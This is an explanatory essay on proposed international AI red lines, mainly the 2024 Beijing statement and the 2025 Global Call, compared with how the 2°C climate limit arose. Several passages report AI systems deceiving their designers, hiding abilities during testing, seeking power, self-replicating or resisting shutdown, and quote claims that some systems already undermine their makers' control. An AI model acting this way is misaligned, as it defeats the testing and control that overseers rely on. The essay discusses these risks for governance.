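# International red lines for AI and the comparison with climate targets

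## What is an AI red line?

An AI red line is a limit that no AI system, and nobody using one, may cross. Governments already set such limits on other technologies. For instance, they have banned chemical weapons outright. Since 2024, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have asked for similar limits on AI. The two best-known proposals are the Beijing statement of March 2024 and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025. The Beijing statement, formally the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The *Global Call*, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

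International climate targets, which aim to limit global warming to 2°C or 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, resemble red lines in that governments agree beforehand on something that must not happen. But the two work quite differently, and the difference determines which dangers a red line can address.

### Uses and behaviours

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for "prohibition rather than managed mitigation". An ordinary safety rule allows a risky product onto the market once its maker has reduced the danger enough, whereas a red line prohibits it whatever precautions the maker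 takes.

A use red line limits what people may do with AI. A common example is social scoring, in which an authority rates citizens on their conduct and treats them accordingly. UNESCO called for a ban on it in its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. A behaviour red line limits what an AI system itself may do or be able to do, regardless of who uses it or what they ask for. The usual example is a system that copies itself without human approval.

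A use red line and a behaviour red line can both apply to the same harm. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives the example of surveillance. A use red line forbids deployers from using a system to follow people through a city, even if the software is able to do so. A behaviour red line requires the developer to build the system so that it will not do this for anyone. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) must then refuse to track the neighbours' movements, even when its user wants it to keep the house secure.

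The two kinds of red line also differ in when they would be enforced. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a Forum council on AI expect use lines to be enforced by penalties after a violation, as laws on human conduct generally are. For behaviour lines, they would add design requirements that systems must meet before release, as aviation regulators do with aircraft.

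Red lines on AI "behaviour" can prohibit either an action, such as a system copying itself, or the ability to perform it. The World Economic Forum list consists of actions that systems must not take, so a system that could take them but reliably does not would comply. The campaign describes behaviour lines as covering what AI systems "can do", and its example would forbid anyone to develop a system capable of replicating without authorisation. Such a system would breach the line as soon as it was developed, even if it never replicated.

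Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, avoid the ambiguity by sorting prohibitions according to whether they address what a system can do (capability), what someone does with it (use), or a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent (outcome). Their sample covers binding and non-binding civilian rules in places that host no developer of the most capable models. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The focus on use is unsurprising because legislators mostly regulate the conduct of people and companies, but the international debate about red lines focuses more on capabilities. Only 39 of the 127 were absolute bans. Most of the others restrict something or attach conditions to it, which falls short of a red line in the campaign's sense.

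### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

Thresholds sound like lines, and people in the field often call them lines. They do a different job.

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability in a model at which set safeguards or a halt are required. AI companies write such thresholds into their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition at the time, which described a threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, that signals a meaningful increase in risk under existing safeguards and a need for a stricter standard. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do the entire job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to strengthen its protections, but the definition did not require the company to give up the model.

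OpenAI came closer to a prohibition. For models above a critical level of skill at cyberattack, it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Even so, the halt ends when the safeguards exist. The pledge that leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 has the same escape built in, since the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A red line has no "unless". (The words "without human approval" in the rule on self-copying are part of the description of the forbidden act. They do not let a developer earn an exemption by adding safeguards.)

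Advocates themselves blur the distinction between company thresholds and prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* presents company policies as behaviour red lines that have begun to operate. So does *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which manages the Global Call campaign with the think tank The Future Society. The agenda does criticise the companies' lines as often weak or vague, and notes that vagueness lets a company reinterpret a rule to make room for its next model. The company thresholds are a useful starting point for drafting red lines, but they do not qualify as prohibitions.

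A risk threshold is a tolerated probability of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler and colleagues at the research institute GovAI, gives the general form: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it directly sets how much risk is too much. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to estimate the probability.

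Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can work together. CeSIA's *AI Red Lines* recommends setting the acceptable risk first and then deriving the capability threshold from it. As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If a regulator tolerates a rise of five percentage points, to 14.5%, then solving 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.145 gives p, the highest acceptable chance of success for each group, as about 0.16%. An AI system may therefore raise each group's chance from 0.10% to at most 0.16%. Testers then look for the level of ability in a model that gives criminals that much help, and this level becomes the capability threshold. In practice, nobody knows the inputs this precisely, and the calculation changes if the AI also brings in new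 groups of attackers.

When a risk estimate passes a set threshold, some response is required, such as the deployment pauses and mandatory audits that Jackson and colleagues mention. Below the threshold, the regulator accepts a known amount of risk. Civil aviation works this way, with a standard of about one catastrophic system failure in a billion flight hours. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, sets only part of such a threshold. It defines the harm as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it requires developers to publish assessments of risks that could plausibly contribute to that harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, it sets no numerical limit on the harm's probability.

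Training-compute thresholds are a cruder measure, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but a developer can work out that number before the model exists. Under the EU's AI Act, as Schwab and colleagues explain, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and its provider must, among other things, test it by trying to make it misbehave. California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 and imposes duties on catastrophic risk and safety incidents for models above it. Training past either threshold is legal, but the thresholds help authorities identify which models to watch. The IDAIS scientists asked governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds as a way to enforce the red lines.

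A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of 76 experts in London, describes a growing tension between compute thresholds and advances in efficiency. If a developer can produce the same dangerous ability with a tenth of the computation, the model can fall below the threshold.

Red lines tend to become numerical thresholds because inspectors need something they can check, and checkable things tend to be numbers. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) met this problem when they discussed a red line on AI systems that do AI research on their own. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. A benchmark score is concrete, but a model can reach it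 without being dangerous, or fall short of it and still be dangerous. The World Economic Forum contributors want a good line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, and they concede that some of their own candidates fall short. Hardly anyone objects to a ban on AI advice about weapons of mass destruction, but what counts as advice depends on how much the person asking already knows.

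### Forbidding an act and capping a condition

All of this concerns what a particular system or its user does. A climate target concerns something else.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, forbids states to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Each breach is the act of a particular state, so an inspector who finds a stockpile can say whose it is, and a state can comply whatever its neighbours do. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the Convention's verification body has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

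A 2°C limit on warming applies to an aggregate condition, meaning a state of the whole world or a whole society that no one actor produces alone. Global mean temperature depends on the past and present emissions of all countries combined. No single power station breaches the limit, and a country can cut its own emissions to zero and still see the world pass 2°C. The limit itself therefore does not prohibit any particular actor from doing anything.

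A ban holds if each of n actors refrains from the forbidden act. That makes n separate conditions, which an inspector can check one at a time. A cap holds if some function of the total, f(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ), stays under the limit, where each e is one actor's contribution. This is a single condition on all the actors together, so no actor has a definite obligation until somebody divides the total into shares. Most disputes in climate diplomacy are about those shares.

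A harm that builds up from many sources does not always need a cap. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments dealt with the thinning of the ozone layer by phasing out the substances responsible, which was possible because a fairly short list of chemicals caused most of the damage. A phase-out is much harder when the sources are too many and too ordinary to list, as with carbon dioxide.

The red lines that campaigners have proposed for AI follow the model of the chemical weapons ban. In each of the campaign's examples, a particular developer, deployer or system would be in breach. This works for an AI model that helps someone build a bomb, but much less well for gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Gradual disempowerment involves no single takeover, and each step towards it can be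 lawful and even sensible for whoever takes it. The share of decisions that people still make is an aggregate condition, like global temperature. If it falls because ten thousand organisations each hand over a little work, it is hard to say which of them crossed a line.

Some advocates see red lines as protection against slow change. CeSIA's *AI Red Lines* calls them one of the only ways to avoid "boiling the frog" and warns that humanity may pass the point of no return without noticing. The slow change it describes, however, is the growth in ability from one model to the next. Each new model has a developer, so a prohibition can stop the next one.

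### Why advocates want prohibitions

Governments already have general principles for AI, such as those the G20 adopted in 2019. Campaigners prefer prohibitions partly because principles leave so much to interpretation, and partly because prohibitions require less agreement. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes them as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Rival governments may disagree about privacy, free speech or who should profit from AI, but none of them gains from a disaster that spreads across borders. Global Partners Digital (2026), which wants governments to treat red lines as part of their human rights obligations, likewise speaks of a "minimum common denominator".

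The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the two presidents went a little further in November 2026 and agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, though neither side had explained how this would work. This suggests that rivals can agree on a prohibition before they agree on what it means, which makes agreement easier to reach but less valuable.

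Prohibiting something too early also has drawbacks. The CeSIA author recalls that OpenAI was afraid to release GPT-2, which now looks harmless, and thinks that banning the next generation of models would probably have been a mistake. The AI researchers in the 2026 interviews were divided over red lines for similar reasons, and some feared that an early line would hold back useful work. One of them, who used to work at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule leaves no room for judgment in hard cases, which also keeps companies under commercial pressure from arguing their way to an exception.

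## What did the 2024 Beijing statement and the 2025 Global Call ask for?

In the Beijing statement, about two dozen scientists and policy experts set out five prohibitions and a plan for enforcing them. In the *Global Call*, several hundred prominent people ask governments to decide together what to prohibit. The scientists could be specific, though single words such as "unduly" cause most of the difficulty in their text. The campaigners wanted the widest possible support and left the specifics to diplomats.

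### The meeting in Beijing

Four computer scientists started IDAIS in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Their first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, ended in a general appeal for cooperation. The red lines came from the second, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and co-hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the event, the group agreed on the text on the first day and on the second took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers report that officials "expressed enthusiasm" but mention no commitment.

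IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists signatories by meeting. Those who signed the Beijing statement included Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Toby Ord, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody on the Beijing list worked at a leading American AI company, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next statement.

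### The five lines

Every red line in the Beijing statement begins with "No AI system" or "No AI systems". IDAIS did not name developers, users or governments in any of them. Taken literally, the red lines restrict AI systems, and only the enforcement plan that follows places duties on people.

The red line on replication and improvement rules out any system that can copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers creating new AI systems that are equally or more capable, so a model could not avoid the restriction by building a successor instead of copying its own files. Like the campaign's example, the line limits a system's capabilities.

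The Beijing statement's rule on self-improvement requires human assistance as well as approval. If an engineer tells a model to produce a better version of itself and the model does all the work overnight, the model had approval but no assistance, so it crosses the red line. The Global Call's later version requires only human authorisation, which the overnight run had, so the question would be whether the model could have started the job without an instruction. Its rule also covers only systems that can improve themselves "significantly". The Beijing statement sets no minimum, so a system that could usefully adjust one of its own settings would breach it.

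On power seeking, the scientists wrote that no system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". This line covers a system's actions rather than its abilities, and its scope depends on the word "unduly". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* questions whether it would cover giving a persuasive answer to a question, or obtaining more computing power to do a harmless job well. The paper suggests a definition along the lines of an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", or else a list of special cases. An inspector could check that definition more easily, but it doesn't distinguish power that people granted from power that the system took, so an assistant that rented many extra servers at its owner's request would breach it.

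Under either wording, the red line covers only what a system does to gain power. If a ministry gives a system control of its benefit payments, the system gains influence without seeking it, so the red line does not apply.

The line on weapons forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Applying it requires comparing what a person can do with and without the system, and the scientists did not say who that person is. A chemistry student might gain a great deal from a system that would teach a state weapons laboratory nothing. "Actors" includes governments, so a model that substantially helped a nuclear power design a new warhead would also cross the line. "Design" does not cover help with buying materials or running a production plant, at least for nuclear weapons. For biological and chemical weapons, the scientists added that no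 system should violate the two conventions that ban them. This wording is loose, since the conventions bind states rather than AI systems. Presumably the scientists meant that no system should help anyone do what the conventions forbid.

No system should be able to "autonomously execute" a cyberattack that results in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A system that writes an intrusion tool for a criminal, who then runs the attack himself, does not cross this line, however much damage follows. The scientists put no figure on "serious", whereas California's law sets its threshold at $1 billion. "Equivalent harm" presumably includes attacks on hospitals or power grids, where the main loss is not money, but they gave no way to convert one kind of loss into the other.

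The deception red line protects the other four. No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of them. A chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund is outside its scope. The scientists were concerned about inspection, because if a model can hide an ability during testing, a clean result on cyberattacks or weapons proves little. The word "consistently" weakens the line, since a system that fooled its makers only once would comply, and one deception just before release might be enough to defeat the inspection.

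The scientists called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later meetings.

### The plan for enforcing them

As a first step, the scientists wanted governments to immediately start registering large models and training runs. Officials would then know which advanced models exist within their borders and have "levers" to stop dangerous ones from spreading or running. National regulators would next adopt requirements aligned across countries. An international audit would check whether each country's regulations met the common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

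The auditors would judge a country's rules, so careful and careless companies in a lax country would both lose their foreign customers. That would give careful companies a reason to press their government for stricter laws. The threat of losing customers would be weaker if the United States, China or the European Union stayed out, because developers from lax countries could still sell there. The scientists also called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, which would share the benefits of AI as well as police its dangers. They did not say which existing body, if any, should do this.

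IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A proof would be much stronger than a test, because it would cover every case within its assumptions and a test covers only what the testers tried. The scientists did not say which of these regulators should require, but they said the methods should be ready before there is a meaningful risk of anyone crossing a line.

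Their last demand was that AI developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. For a company with a $9 billion budget, that would be at least $3 billion. The text doesn't define safety spending, so a company could count work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, which it would do anyway because customers want it.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

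The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt mainly with enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the meeting's aim as working out mechanisms for the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the burden of proof would fall on the developer, who would submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis meant to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release.

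The Venice signatories also asked for authorities in each country that could respond to AI emergencies, and an international body to bring them together. They wanted developers and authorities to keep monitoring models after release, and to report how far AI has become part of critical systems. This is one of the few proposals in the series that would measure society's dependence on AI as well as the behaviour of individual models. They proposed global funds for safety and verification research that would grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research, but did not specify a third, as the Beijing statement had. Zhang, a founder of the series, said afterwards that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the IDAIS statements in making policy, but he named no particular law.

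At the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the signatories wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, pointed out that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. (Concordia's chief executive was a signatory.) The group again asked for safety assurance from developers, and for research on systems that are safe by design. It also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Most of the Beijing red lines had limited what a system could do, whereas the Shanghai ones limited its actions and had to be verifiable by others.

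The London meeting of April 2026 focused instead on what criminals, terrorists and lone individuals could do with AI. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, and a research group at Oxford hosted it, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, which Zhang founded, published the full text in a news item, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year people with minimal resources would have some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have, and they thought some damage was already likely. For biology, where they saw the same trend moving more slowly, they asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and limits on who may use the most dangerous AI tools.

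The London text does not use the phrase "red line". It calls on governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber ability above which a model must undergo testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a "legal compact" so that they do not depend on voluntary promises alone. The delays are "not necessarily permanent", so a developer could release the model once the testing and repairs were complete. Companies already set capability thresholds of this kind for themselves, but these would have the force of law. Loss of control over AI, which lay behind most of the Beijing lines, comes up only in the closing warning. The scientists may have judged that the cyber threat was too close to wait for prohibitions, but the group that made red lines prominent was by then asking for something weaker and easier to obtain.

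### The text and signatories of the Global Call

*Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and have robust enforcement mechanisms. The signatories want these lines to be "clear and verifiable", to build on existing agreements and company pledges, and to hold all developers of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The dangers they list range from engineered pandemics and disinformation to mass unemployment and human rights violations. They say that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, and that "meaningful human control" will become harder to exert in the coming years.

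Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Call at the UN on 22 September 2025. Three organisations ran it at first: CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded. The launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories. They included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), from China's state broadcaster, highlighted the signatories who worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

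By late July 2026 the campaign's site listed more than 300 people, over 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers. It also listed 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards, but the figure of ten at launch left out the Turing Award, so the two are not comparable. At least nine people who signed the Beijing statement also signed the Call, including Hinton, Bengio and Yao. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the Call too. He and the other employees signed as individuals. The organisations listed include the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, but none of the four companies that CGTN mentioned.

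Everything else people attribute to the Call comes from a long Q&A on its website, where the organisers warn that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. A former president who signed the Call endorsed its four paragraphs, but not necessarily any example or treaty design in the Q&A.

The organisers say in these answers that a treaty should contain three things: a clear list of prohibitions, verification mechanisms that auditors can check, and an independent body, set up by the member states, to oversee the treaty. National governments would write the prohibitions into their own law, license advanced systems and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could check systems from any country.

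The Call asks for operational red lines with enforcement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' timetable would only have brought governments to the start of negotiations by then. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a fuller set. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would consider a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch talks on a binding treaty.

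### Ten examples and six domains

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* do not endorse any particular red line. They leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, and offer examples of the kind of limit that they think could win broad agreement. Six are use red lines:

- leaving nuclear launch decisions, or critical decisions in nuclear command, to an AI system;
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear human accountability;
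- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- deploying AI that leads users to believe they are talking to a person;
- generating child sexual abuse material, or enabling hidden or manipulative contact with minors;
- manipulating large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts.

The other four are behaviour red lines:

- uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack;
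- deployment of systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction;
- development or deployment of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation;
- development of systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them.

Each example prohibits someone's use, release or development of a system, so these rules would be easier to write into law than the Beijing lines. The cyberattack rule is weaker than the Beijing one. The Beijing scientists wanted no system to be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack alone, whereas the campaign's example forbids only the "uncontrolled release" of such a system, so a company could build one and keep it under guard. The weapons rule is stricter because it drops the word "substantially" from the Beijing line. Read strictly, it would ban deploying a chatbot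 that gave a weapons programme any help at all.

In the persuasion example, a system crosses the line only if it persuades better than human experts and somebody is using it to manipulate large numbers of people. A company could therefore sell an extraordinarily persuasive system as long as nobody used it that way. At the London workshop that followed up the Call in December 2025, some participants proposed a stricter rule, according to The Future Society. It would keep such a system off the market once it had shown the ability to shift beliefs on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large share of its users, whatever its buyers intended.

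The Call lists mass unemployment among the dangers, but none of the ten examples addresses it. The example on children comes closest to dealing with slow harm. In it, the organisers note that harms to children are "cumulative and may not be immediately visible", and add a duty to keep monitoring products after release.

Since the launch, the campaign has held six workshops in five countries. The organisers report that the same six risk domains came up "independently" at every one: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber abilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. "Independently" overstates this, since at least the London session built directly on the Call. The London participants named all six, merging manipulation with children's safety, and added human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure.

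People can also agree that a domain needs red lines without agreeing on where to draw them. According to The Future Society, the London lines had notable support but not full consensus. On loss of control, participants discussed banning models that update themselves while in use and denying advanced models access to large financial or cloud services. Others objected that any limit would look arbitrary because companies already use AI to improve AI. On children, some wanted strict bans, while others feared that broad restrictions would infringe children's right to free expression.

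### What has changed since the launch

The wording of the demand may have shifted. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, in its account of the launch, says the campaign wanted an "international political agreement". The organisers' press release of 22 September already used "international agreement", as did the text of the Call by February 2026. The organisers either dropped "political" early on or were using both phrases at once. The difference matters legally because a political agreement is usually a non-binding declaration, whereas an "international agreement" can be a declaration or a treaty. Without "political", the demand no longer points to the weaker of the two.

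The site now names only CeSIA and The Future Society as managing the campaign, although it still lists Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley centre's executive director, among the organisers. The organisers have also added the chemical weapons and landmine bans to their list of treaty precedents.

### The missing word "extinction"

The Beijing statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", but the Global Call does not mention extinction. When some supporters said they were disappointed, the organisers replied that they had hesitated for a long time and decided against putting extinction at the centre because most heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign. They instead built the text around the loss of meaningful human control, which they regard as a step towards most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early conversations with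 signatories had suggested that policymakers found loss of control more concrete.

The reasoning is plausible, though the organisers gave no count of the signatures they would have lost. Individual signatories could still be blunter than the text. In his statement for the launch, Russell urged world powers to make sure that highly capable AI is not the last event in human history.

One critic objected more fundamentally that the examples leave out superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Separate bans on weapons or self-copying might do little to restrain such a system, and a campaign that avoids the subject could make it seem less serious. The organisers answered that the red line on self-improvement would cover the systems that come before superintelligence. But, as the critic replied, companies already use AI to write code and help train models. A human who approves whatever the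 AI proposes would hardly slow it down. The organisers' answer works only if someone can define how much autonomy in AI research is too much, which their example does not do.

Other readers defended leaving out extinction. They thought the term was vague or would lead people to dismiss the subject as science fiction. One preferred "disempowerment", since people could lose control of their future without dying out. Another observed that gradual disempowerment could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability. The Call's wording at least leaves room for that possibility. A text about extinction would have drawn attention to the most extreme outcome and away from the loss of control that might precede it.

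In the table, the Call's entries on example lines and treaty design come from the organisers' answers, which the signatories did not sign.

| | IDAIS Beijing statement | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | September 2025 |
| Signatories | About two dozen scientists, policy experts and company figures | Over 200 people and 70 organisations at launch; over 300 and 90 by July 2026 |
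| Main danger | Catastrophic or existential risk from misuse and loss of control | Loss of meaningful human control, among many other harms |
| Red lines | Five, all on AI behaviour | None endorsed; six use and four behaviour examples |
| Who must comply | AI systems, with duties on developers and regulators | Developers, deployers and states |
| Enforcement | Registration; market access for countries that pass an international audit | A treaty with a list of prohibitions, verification and an independent body |
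| Burden of proof | On developers | Not specified in the Call |
| Safety spending | At least a third of AI research budgets | No figure |
| Deadline | None | End of 2026 |

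## How did climate policy arrive at an agreed limit?

The 2°C limit took 40 years to get from an economist's working paper into a treaty. Over that time, different groups justified the number in different ways. Governments agreed on it even though scientists never established that warming becomes dangerous at exactly that point.

### A remark in a working paper

In the mid-1970s the economist William Nordhaus spent a year at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. He told IIASA (2019) that he shared an office there with a climatologist, who asked whether he knew about climate change. Nordhaus knew a little, and began a study project that led to his *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975).

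Nordhaus suggested keeping the effects of carbon dioxide within the normal range of long-term climatic variation. He wrote that temperatures more than 2 or 3°C above the average at the time would take the climate outside anything observed over the last several hundred thousand years. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) identifies this as the first suggestion of 2°C as a critical limit and reports that he gave no data or references for it. In a 1977 version he called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory", and by 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion.

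The remark was also less precise than the later limit. Nordhaus gave a range, and in the text he measured warming from the temperature of the 1970s, while a graph in the 1977 version measured it from the early 1880s. The world had warmed a little in between, so 2°C of warming meant a higher temperature in the text than in the graph.

### An upper limit and an undefined danger

The number played little part in policy for more than a decade. It reappeared in Rijsberman and Swart's *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (1990), a report of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a body sponsored by two UN agencies and an international council of scientific unions. The contributors wanted a way to measure progress, and they agreed on indicators and targets at a workshop in Rotterdam.

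The 1990 group proposed two temperature thresholds with different levels of risk. The higher was 2°C, beyond which they expected rapidly growing risks of "grave damage to ecosystems" and of non-linear responses, in which a little extra warming has a disproportionate effect. They chose this number out of concern about damage, while Nordhaus had reached it because he worried about leaving the range of past climates. The group also thought that the speed of warming mattered, and wanted governments to review the targets periodically instead of waiting for certainty.

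Governments did not set a numerical limit when they wrote the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. The aim in Article 2 is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means caused by people. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues point out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that Article 2 specifies neither the level nor a way to judge what is dangerous.

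The political scientist David Victor watched much of the drafting as a graduate student. He recalled in *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (The New York Times, 2014) that the negotiators carefully avoided a single number. A later effort to interpret Article 2, including a meeting in Fortaleza, Brazil, failed because scientists could not agree on single indicators.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, did not settle the matter either. In its 2001 assessment, it listed several "reasons for concern", such as the loss of unique ecosystems and the uneven spread of damage between countries, but declined to combine them into one "bottom line". The IPCC (2007) explained that defining dangerous interference "inherently involves normative judgements", meaning judgements about values, which science can inform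 but not make.

The vague wording was still useful to advocates of 2°C. Countries all over the world had ratified the convention, so they were legally committed to preventing something they had not defined. Advocates could present 2°C as an interpretation of that commitment, which is easier than asking governments for a new one. Jaeger and Jaeger make this legal argument for the 2009 declarations, which were not themselves binding.

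### The tolerable window

The German government's Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) supplied a calculation in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995). The council wrote the statement for the convention's first conference, which Angela Merkel chaired in Berlin as environment minister.

The council began with the temperatures of about the last 800,000 years, the period that shaped today's ecosystems. It estimated that the global mean had ranged from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the last warm period before ours. It allowed an extra half-degree at each end, which gave a tolerable window from 9.9 to 16.6°C. The mean in 1995 was about 15.3°C, which left room for 1.3°C of further warming. Adding the 0.7°C of warming since pre-industrial times gives a limit of 2°C.

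The half-degree allowance was a judgement. Without it, the same calculation gives 1.5°C, and with a full-degree allowance it gives 2.5°C.

The council fixed the window first and then used simple models to find which emission paths would stay inside it, rather than forecasting the damage from a given path. WBGU called this an "inverse scenario". People decided what was tolerable, and models calculated what emissions that would permit. A press release from WBGU (1995) described the edge of the window as the climate change "just about tolerable for mankind and nature".

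Jaeger and Jaeger give much of the credit for what followed to the physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who supplied the reasoning behind the council's number and persuaded Merkel of it. In 1996 the Council of the European Union, citing the serious risks and the speed of the change, declared that average temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level. The EU's 25 heads of government endorsed the same limit in 2005.

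### From Copenhagen to Paris

The limit became worldwide in stages, and governments kept attributing it to scientists. In July 2009 the leaders of the G8, the group of large industrial economies, recognised "the scientific view" that warming should not exceed 2°C. The Copenhagen Accord used nearly the same words that December, though the conference took note of the accord without adopting it.

Scientific advisers proposed the limit in their 1990 and 1995 reports, and many scientists supported it, but the IPCC deliberately took no position on it. Knutti and colleagues write that no scientific assessment "ever defended or recommended a particular target". This is true of the IPCC's assessments but overlooks the advisers' 1990 report. Jaeger and Jaeger observed that policymakers treated the limit as a scientific result while scientists treated it as a political issue. This may have helped the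 limit gain acceptance, since neither group had to defend the choice as its own.

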